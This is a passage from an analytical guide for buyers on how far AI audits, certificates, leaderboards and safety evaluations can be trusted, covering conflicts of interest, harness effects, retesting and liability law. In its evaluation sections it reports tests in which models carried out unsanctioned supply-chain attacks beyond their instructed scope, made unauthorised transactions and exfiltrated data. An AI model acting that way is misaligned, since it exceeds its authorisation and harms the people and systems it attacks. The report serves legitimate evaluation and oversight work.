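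TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The changes count in its favour, since a seal can do some good by improving a poor site. The 12% is much weaker evidence, because an examiner can fail that many applicants without failing the ones that deserve to fail.

A better objection is that the two organisations judged different things. TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal information, and SiteAdvisor rated their safety, so a site could do well on one and badly on the other. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He compared certified sites with uncertified ones, not a certifier paid by its clients with one paid by somebody else, so his figures can't show how much of the problem was due to payment.

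The study's finding about which companies seek certification is the part that is useful for AI. A demanding certificate may attract mostly careful vendors, but the first to apply for a cheap, easy one may be the vendors who most need to reassure buyers. A buyer can't tell which kind a new AI seal is from the number of companies that hold it.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans and paid credit rating agencies to grade the bundles. If someone at one agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Scholl describes this practice and argues that AI verifiers would behave as the agencies did.

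Vendors can make a pass less reliable by shopping around, even if every examiner is honest. Suppose that each examiner passes 20% of unsound systems by mistake, and a vendor can try three examiners and publish only the best result. If their mistakes are independent, an unsound system has about a 49% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8^3). Nearly all sound systems would also pass at least once, so with the figures at the start of this section, the chance that a passing system is sound would fall from 95% to about 89%.

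Duflo and colleagues summarise two 2011 studies that looked for bias in ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency that judged the same kind of security. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

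These comparisons were not experiments, so the companies that brought in the most business may have differed in other ways. But they are consistent with the Gujarat results, and they come from large firms with reputations to protect. That makes it harder to dismiss the Gujarat results as a problem of small auditors in a poorly supervised market.

The resemblance to AI is closest for audits of frontier developers, because there are so few of these companies that an auditor that loses one as a client loses a large part of its market. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier with hundreds of small clients can better afford to refuse one.

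### Allegations against a compliance vendor

Compliance start-ups sell software that helps vendors prepare for a SOC 2 examination, and some also put them in touch with an auditor. The AICPA, the accountants' institute, says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about one such company. The notice doesn't name the company, but the description fits Delve.

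In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former customer, accused Delve of selling fake compliance. The writer alleges in *Delve* that the company broke AICPA and ISO rules by acting as the auditor itself and generating assessments in advance. According to the post, customers had little to do except adopt ready-made documents and click "save" on forms that Delve had already filled in.

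Delve denies this. Its founders said in April that the posts mixed invented claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context, and that their author was a malicious actor who had bought the service under false pretences to steal company data. But the chief executive, Karun Kaushik, conceded that "we grew too fast and fell short of our own standard" and apologised to customers for the inconvenience. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that he offered every customer a free re-audit by a new network of auditors, and that the start-up investor Y Combinator had parted ways with the company.

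There seems to be no official finding so far. In its notice, the AICPA promises to act against any members who broke professional standards and to help state regulators deal with unlicensed auditors, but it gives no outcome. In May, the law firm Jackson Lewis wrote in Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* that the claims were disputed and the situation was still unfolding.

Because the allegations remain unproven, they do not show how often SOC 2 auditors give way to the people who pay them. They do draw attention to an arrangement that could increase the pressure to give way. An auditor that finds its clients through one software company might lose all of them by displeasing that company, whereas an auditor hired directly would lose only the client it displeased. The AICPA evidently sees some risk here, since the same page directs accountants to ethics guidance on business arrangements with SOC 2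 tool providers.

Jackson Lewis also suggests that readers should be suspicious of a report of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations. That suspicion is reasonable, because an examiner who passes 95% of sound companies would have less than a 1% chance of passing 100 sound companies in a row.

### Who funds the evaluators

The evaluators that test frontier models are mostly nonprofits, and they have grown quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, raised $40 million the same month.

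METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for reviewing the Hugging Face incident. It did accept free model use worth $400,000, but that is less than 1% of the money it had just raised, so the gift is unlikely to have bought a favourable report. Access is a more plausible source of pressure, because METR can find other donors but only OpenAI can let it into OpenAI. Its investigators admitted that they worried about future invitations.

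Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that being unpaid doesn't guarantee that an auditor is unbiased. An auditor who publishes an unfavourable report must also ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Anthropic justifies paying Accenture for evaluations on the grounds that the work is urgent. It acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would copy one part of the Gujarat reforms, the central pool, but Duflo and colleagues warn that without random assignment, companies could still shop for a favourable auditor. Random assignment would be difficult in AI at present because so few evaluators can do the work and each has its own speciality.

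Andrew Freedman of Fathom puts more faith in government oversight. He told CNBC that without it, evaluators that rely on the big laboratories for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is probably right about the danger, but his remedy, a government licence, is less convincing by itself, since the credit rating agencies and the auditors in Gujarat both had official approval. In Gujarat, the rechecks let the regulator find out whether an auditor deserved to keep that approval.

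Advocates of auditing have funders too. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits and had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target by its launch. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* lists AIUC and employees of leading AI companies among the donors. Brundage presents the employees' gifts as a sign that insiders want more accountability, which is plausible. AIUC, however, sells certification and insurance for AI agents and would gain business if audits became normal. A buyer should know that the case for more auditing comes partly from people with a stake in the market for it, though this is no reason to reject the proposal, whose arguments readers can judge for themselves.

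### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on frank answers from a developer's employees, whoever pays for the evaluation. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations,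 and he took this as a suggestion that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any and calls the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. They denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI does not dismiss people for that. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with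 an outside safety organisation, and that OpenAI told the newspaper the misconduct went further.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what the breach was. It generally keeps such matters private, and an employer can have good reasons for that. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company may have a real confidentiality rule and enforce it more strictly against employees who have criticised it.

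For a buyer, the effect on the remaining staff matters more than who was right. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If employees believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, they will say less, and the evaluator may not realise what it has missed.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. It had not done so by November, when METR and three other evaluators signed agreements with the company.

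### Arena's paying customers

Arena sells evaluations to some of the companies whose models it ranks. The service, announced in LMArena's *New Product*, offers AI developers and other businesses detailed assessments based on visitors' feedback, along with samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery dates. Sales appear to be substantial, judging by the title of Angelopoulos's post about the company's revenue, *$100M in eight months*.

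In its defence, LMArena promised to evaluate every model by the same method "with no preferential treatment", and to rank all publicly released models regardless of commercial interest. It also promised to keep the leaderboard free, continue publishing important datasets, and offer flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models.

Arena is better protected than an auditor against bias from payment in one respect. Its voters don't know whose answers they are comparing, so a developer can't win their favor by becoming a customer. An auditor knows that the client is paying and decides whether that client passes.

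Money could more easily influence the rules. Arena's staff decide how often a model appears, how to correct for style and how many private variants a company may test. Outsiders can read the published code and the log of changes, so they might notice a new rule that favoured a large customer. A decision not to adopt a rule is much harder to notice. For example, a strict limit on private variants would make the ranking fairer, but it would presumably also reduce the number of evaluations Arena could sell.

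Arena's promise about sampling does not rule out this kind of influence. Arena said that a "sizable portion" of sampling would always go to publicly available and open-source models, but it gave no figure. Each vote on an unreleased model takes visitor time that could have gone to a public one, and a customer with a guaranteed delivery date needs its votes by that date.

A customer may also rise in the ranking without favouritism, by using the feedback it buys to make its next model appeal more to voters. Arena's public datasets reduce this advantage, but a paying customer gets feedback on its own models, including ones that nobody else has seen.

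A researcher could test Arena's ranking for bias with the method that Strobl and Xia used for credit ratings. The researcher would compare Arena's ranks with those from a site that doesn't sell to developers, and check whether the difference grows with the amount each developer pays Arena. Arena would have to disclose who its customers are and what they pay. Scale AI's rival ranking wouldn't work as the comparison, because Scale also depends on AI developers for its income.

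## Whether the result covers the version being bought

Even an honest, thorough and well-paid examiner may test something other than what the buyer will use. Buyers use systems built around a model. A customer-service agent, for example, combines one version of a model with instructions, tools such as an order database, permission to issue refunds, and filters that block some requests and replies. Software called a harness connects these parts. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the harness determines which tools the model can reach and what it remembers between requests. A test result applies to the combination the examiner ran and may not hold for another combination built on the same model.

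### One model, two scores on the same day

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games whose rules players must work out by trial and error. The score depends partly on how few actions a player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. ARC-AGI-3 tests ability, not safety, but the two results show how much the software around a model can affect its score.

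With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

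ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **Max** | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published headline scores come from different rows. At equal effort, the harnesses' scores differ by 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at "high". Changing only the effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only about 3 in the adapter. In the standard harness, "low" also scored worse than "none". A buyer therefore can't assume that a setting will have the same effect in one system as in another.

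ARC Prize treats the two scores as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it. OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use the same settings as its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. That is good advice for people who buy those products, though it also favours OpenAI's scores. A company that connects Astra to its own software and discards the reasoning between requests may get performance closer to the lower score.

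Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. TNW also cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI raised Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5% after the launch. The higher score reflects a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol, so no customer could have bought that configuration. OpenAI told Fortune it was looking into reversing the change.

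### An instruction that helped one model more than another

Configuration also affects safety results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's models did tasks in realistic workplace applications, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that lists when the agent must stop for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The table shows how often each kind of harmful outcome occurred.

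| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any misaligned outcome** | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| **Unauthorised transactions** | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| **Data exfiltration** | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. It made much less difference to Astra, which had less room to improve, and it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks at all. These are OpenAI's own, deliberately hard tests, so the rates don't predict ordinary use, but comparing each model with and without the policy is still useful to a buyer. OpenAI's users get the policy by default. A company that builds its own agent on Sol and leaves the policy out could have a considerably riskier product than one that keeps it, even though both can truthfully say they use Sol.

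The tests in the system card also used different configurations. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the safeguards it uses in production, but Gray Swan tested for prompt injection with safeguards enabled. In its deception tests, OpenAI left out an instruction discouraging such behaviour that it includes in all its products. Each choice is defensible, and the card discloses them, but a vendor who copies one number into a sales document will probably leave out the conditions.

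### Tests with the safeguards switched off

OpenAI says it protects its models against cyber misuse in layers, with refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and later detection of abuse. A test with the classifiers off covers only part of the product.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a pre-release version of Astra. On 28 September, it reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (code that other people's programs depend on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, while Astra's rate was 29.2%. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still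 occasionally attacked simulated targets outside them.

AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity, so these figures don't show that the public product attacks anyone at that rate. Even if a customer gave Astra the same tasks under the same conditions, the rate of completed attacks would depend on the share that the safeguards stop, which this test didn't measure. If they stopped 95%, attacks would succeed in about 1.5% of runs (0.292 × 0.05). If they stopped 99.9%, attacks would succeed in about 0.03%.

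The simulation also differed from a workplace. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A manager who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation.

The test doesn't show that the public product is safe either. Nobody had asked Astra to attack those targets, so the classifiers would be blocking something the model sometimes tries to do unprompted. AISI thinks Astra could attempt this outside a simulation. It adds that sandboxing (confining an agent to a closed environment) and monitoring may also be needed, and that both could become less reliable as models improve. Running the same test again with the classifiers on would tell a buyer more about the product, because comparing the two results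 would show how much of the protection comes from the classifiers.

Examiners have a good reason to switch safeguards off: they want to know what a model can do if someone gets past them. In its account of an incident during tests of other models in July, AISI said it disables developers' filters to bring out a model's underlying capabilities. It said the combination of disabled filters and open internet access did not reflect how companies offer such models to the public.

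Safeguards may also differ between customers. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI requires extra security checks before it gives users wider access to the cybersecurity abilities of Astra's successor. A security firm with that access probably uses something closer to what AISI tests than an ordinary office does, so AISI's findings are more relevant to the firm.

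### How long a result lasts

OpenAI soon replaced GPT-6 Astra. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 75 days after the earlier model's card and 50 days after AISI's report on that model. OpenAI held back an intermediate version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A buyer therefore can't assume that a newer model will behave better than an older one or pass the same tests.

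A live ranking copes best with this pace, but the old version's votes still describe only the old version, and a vendor may go on quoting them. (In the Llama 4 case, the ranked version and the downloadable one differed from the start.)

AIUC-1 includes quarterly retests. If a vendor replaced its model every 75 days, on a schedule unrelated to the retests, each new version would wait about 45 days on average for its first retest, more than half its time as the current version. The 75-day figure is one interval between two OpenAI releases, which is weak evidence of how often vendors replace models, and many keep a model longer. But a buyer can repeat the calculation with a vendor's own release dates. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest as well as the certificate, because the certificate reflects only the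 annual audit.

At the same pace, about five versions would appear between two yearly surveillance visits for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and about 15 over the certificate's usual three-year term. The certificate can stay valid throughout because it covers procedures, not models. A buyer should ask whether what the examiner looked at has changed, which matters more than the report's age.

### Changes that void a result

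The table gives a reasonable default for a buyer who has a clean test result for an agent and learns that the vendor has changed something.

| Change | What happens to the earlier clean result |
|---|---|
| **New model version** | It no longer applies until someone repeats the tests |
| **New tool or data source** | It no longer covers tasks in which the agent can use the addition |
| **Safeguard removed or weakened** | It no longer applies, unless the examiner tested without that safeguard |
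| **Wider permissions** | It doesn't cover the new actions, or old mistakes that can now do more damage |
| **New instructions, harness or reasoning setting** | It is in doubt until a repeat of some of the tests gives similar results |

The direction of a change matters too. If an agent passed with its filters off and with permission to make payments, it will probably also be safe with filters on and no access to money. If it failed with every safeguard in place, removing one is unlikely to help. This reasoning works only while the model stays the same, and even then it is not fully reliable, since more reasoning effort sometimes lowered Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

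A model can change while its name stays the same, so buyers may not notice. OpenAI notes in the Astra system card that its comparison figures for models already on sale may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore does not identify exactly what an examiner tested. The buyer needs a version identifier or at least a date.

ISO's management-system standards generally require a certified company to reassess its risks when it plans a significant change, and to tell its certifier about major changes to the management system. Replacing a product's model would normally require this reassessment, but the company does it itself, and the auditors don't have to return before their next scheduled audit. A buyer can ask to see the reassessment, which will be more informative about the new model than the certificate.

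AIUC-1 assesses a specific deployment of an agent, so a change of model affects the result more. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) lists formal approval processes among the scheme's controls, but neither that guide nor Zeltser's review mentions a duty to retest when a vendor changes the model between quarterly tests. Unless AIUC or the vendor confirms otherwise, a buyer should assume that the next scheduled retest will be the first outside check on the change.

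The original scope may also have been narrow. Schellman says that a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest. That order is sensible, but it leaves the company's other agents uncertified. AIUC helps the vendor fix gaps before it runs the technical tests, so the certificate describes the agent with those fixes in place. If the vendor later loosens one of them, the agent is no longer the one AIUC tested. Zeltser tells buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He warns that if the scope is given only as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer's organisation uses.

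A security result can also become outdated without any change by the vendor, because attackers improve. In December, AISI published a test in which AI models tried to take over a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. An assessor who tested the network only with Sol would have passed it, even though both Astra models could take it over.

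AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no security staff to respond to the attack. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the test doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A buyer would be wise to apply that advice to a vendor's old security tests as well as its own.

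## Who answers when an assessment is wrong

Suppose a retailer buys a customer-service agent that ranks high on Arena and holds a current certificate. In its second month, the agent pays out $400,000 in refunds to people who never bought anything, and the retailer wants its money back.

The retailer's best claim is usually against the vendor, because the two have a contract. But software contracts often cap damages at about a year's fees. If the retailer pays $60,000 a year, it may have to bear the other $340,000 itself, so it might also seek compensation from whoever vouched for the agent.

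### Suing the leaderboard or the certifier

The retailer would probably get nothing from Arena, whose terms of use disclaim all warranties. Even without those terms, the retailer would have to show that the rank was wrong. In most cases the rank would be right, since voters did prefer the model's answers.

The certifier did make a formal statement, but to the vendor that hired it. If the certifier's work was careless, an accreditation body can suspend its accreditation, and a state board can discipline an accountant. Neither penalty compensates the retailer, which has no contract with the certifier and would have to sue it for negligence.

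American courts have long been wary of negligence claims against auditors by people who weren't their clients. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a balance sheet that an accounting firm had certified for a borrower. New York's highest court held that the lender could sue the accountants for fraud but not for negligence, because it wasn't their client. California's Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), with an exception for people whom the auditor specifically meant to influence.

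The courts were mainly concerned about how large the liability could be. If a certifier charges $50,000 for an audit and 2,000 customers each lose $400,000 after relying on the certificate, the claims come to $800 million, and few firms would do the work on those terms. The same reasoning gives the least protection to buyers who rely on a public certificate, such as a website badge, because the certifier can't have had each reader in mind. A SOC 2 report normally states which kinds of reader it is for, including the vendor's customers, so a customer who received one has a somewhat better case against the auditor.

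Courts sometimes let buyers sue the organization that endorsed a product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in her new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal. Her position was close to that of a company that relied on an AI certificate, except that she was physically injured. Courts are generally more willing to hear claims for physical injury than claims for lost money, which most business buyers would be making.

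The retailer would also have to prove that the certifier was careless. A wrong result doesn't prove this, because an examiner can follow the standard properly and still miss a flaw. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not have been wrong at all, because it covers only the vendor's procedures. AIUC-1 gives a buyer more grounds for dispute because it covers the agent's behaviour.

These rules vary between states and countries, and no court seems to have ruled on a mistaken AI certificate yet. Meanwhile, legislators have started writing audit duties into statute.

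### Six laws compared

The table covers laws in force or enacted by December 2026.

| Law | Who must have an audit | Who may do it | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | The largest frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation, for the developer |
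| **California SB 813** | Nobody | Verification organisations that the state designates | The criteria for designation | The organisation can lose its designation |
| **California AB 1405** | Nobody, but it regulates audits of compliance with state law | Only registered auditors, from 2029 | The auditor's registry entry | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Nobody | Not applicable | The developer's own safety framework and reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for the developer |
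| **EU AI Act** | Makers of some high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Bodies that a national authority has approved | For many systems, an entry in an EU database | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| **New York City's Local Law 144** | Employers that use automated hiring tools, yearly | An independent auditor | A summary of the results | Up to $500, then up to $1,500 per violation, for the employer |

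### The Illinois audit

Illinois has gone furthest with frontier developers. Its audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies the requirement to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

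The Act addresses several problems that weaken private audits. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can require the auditor to read those versions on the premises and take no notes. The report must explain the method, disclose conflicts of interest, name everyone who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, and it must describe and justify any redactions as far as secrecy allows.

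The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires each developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Because the developer chooses its own danger thresholds, it sets many of the criteria for its own audit. A company that carefully follows a weak framework could receive a better report than one that sometimes breaks an ambitious framework.

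The report's subject is also narrow. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without human supervision. The retailer's bad refunds fall far outside that definition. Someone choosing a customer-service agent would learn from the report whether the maker of the underlying model keeps its promises about extreme risks, which is worth knowing, but would learn very little about whether the agent handles refunds correctly.

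The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million would be 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. That is also about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately deep audit to cost, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more than one that commissioned it. The larger fine for later violations and the embarrassment of having no report to publish are better reasons to comply.

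The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does bad work. Only the Attorney General can bring a case for the civil penalty, and customers can't sue under the Act. They keep any rights they have under other laws, and if they sue under those laws, a published report that described a fault the developer then ignored could be useful evidence. But they can't use the state's freedom of information law to get the unredacted report or the auditor's working papers, because the Act exempts both.

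New York's amended RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, does not require such an audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois closely followed the New York law's definitions, thresholds and structure, but added the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the New York law with California's frontier AI law and parts of the EU AI Act as rules under which developers generally assess and disclose their own risks. A vendor may therefore say that its model "complies with the RAISE Act" without any outsider having checked.

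### California regulates the auditors

California's two laws of September 2026 mostly concern the examiners. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting a "covered" audit. The legislative analysis in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one of controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says the ban applies to any AI audit, which is too broad. A certifier that checks a company against ISO/IEC 42001 because customers want the certificate seems to fall outside the ban.

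Registered auditors must follow recognised industry standards, keep their records for at least ten years and sign a statement that they did the audit as the law requires. The public can report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

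Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters reproduces, barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward still has a reason to assess the client leniently.

Being on the registry is weak evidence of an auditor's skill. An auditor must file a description of its services, its operating procedure and any accreditations, but the analysis mentions no required exam. The audit report goes to the audited company, so a buyer sees it only if that company shares it.

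SB 813 is meant to identify competent auditors. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, misrepresentations or poor work. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires designated organisations to report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but doesn't require them to publish their findings about any AI system. The agency must also state prominently on its website that publishing the criteria is not an endorsement of any system.

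The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing is immature and lacks comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. That description is fair, but it is also a reason to start registering auditors before the law requires many audits. Cost may be the stronger objection, since the agency expected to spend $5–10 million a year on the auditor registry.

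### Can AI auditing become a profession?

AI auditors have no profession equivalent to medicine or accountancy, whose members can lose the right to practise. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or closely related fields. The interviewees agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but they didn't agree on how much of each or on who should certify auditors.

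Groves and colleagues conclude that certifying auditors is "not a silver bullet". Some interviewees feared that it wouldn't make practice consistent enough to improve the results, and some practitioners felt that standards already constrain what they can look at. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, because auditing a bank's AI takes different knowledge from auditing a social network's. We can't tell from fifteen interviews how common these views are, but separate tracks would address a real problem, because a buyer couldn't tell from a single title of "certified AI auditor" whether the holder had ever tested an agent with access to payments.

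They also define the parties differently from ISO/IEC. They call an auditor second-party if it has a contract with the company it examines, and third-party only if it doesn't. An auditor that an Illinois developer hires and pays as a "third party" would therefore be second-party. A buyer who reads "third-party audit" in a brochure should find out who signed the contract, which also determines who can sue the auditor.

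Virginia may go further than a registry and license AI auditors. Its legislature has told a state commission to recommend licensing legislation, and the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects a bill in early 2027.

### Outside assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and education. A "notified body", an outside examiner approved by a national authority, mainly assesses some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Providers of biometric systems can often avoid this outside assessment by applying official European standards in full.

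The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the relevant date, a vendor can't truthfully present a certificate as proof that it has met a high-risk duty already in force.

The EU puts more responsibility on the examiner than Illinois does. Notified bodies can be fined, and they must carry liability insurance unless their government takes on the risk. Insurance helps an injured customer only if the customer has a claim. In a 2017 case about a notified body that had approved a manufacturer of faulty breast implants, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the body's role was to protect patients, but left the conditions for suing it mostly to national law. A buyer's chances of successfully suing a careless notified body may therefore depend on the country.

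### Licensed verifiers and protection from lawsuits

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments set safety outcomes for AI and license competing private regulators to achieve them. Fathom's proposal is similar, but Scholl points out that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, whereas Fathom's verifier could only refuse certification and would lose income by doing so.

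A developer that opts in would get partial protection from liability. Supporters have a reasonable case, because negligence law doesn't specify in advance how much testing is enough, and few companies would volunteer for a demanding examination with nothing in return.

But liability also gives developers a reason to make products safe. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of a fault that would cost customers $10 million, and fixing it costs $3 million. A developer liable for all the damage expects to lose $5 million, so it makes the repair. If certification shields it from 60% of the liability, it expects to lose only $2 million, and leaving the fault alone becomes cheaper. The protection does no harm if the verifier insists on the repair. But if Scholl is right that competing verifiers will ask for as little as the government allows, customers would lose part of their claim against the developer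 and get a weak examination in exchange.

California considered a bill offering legal immunity in return for certification, but removed the immunity before passing it. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. The first draft gave "civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application" that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the law as passed, a company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim that its AI caused harm.

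The final wording is much better for buyers. A vendor can show a court its audit as evidence of care, and the customer can reply that the audit never covered payments. But the wording gives vendors less reason to take part. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary, so its reach will depend heavily on whether customers and insurers ask for it.

### The White House accord

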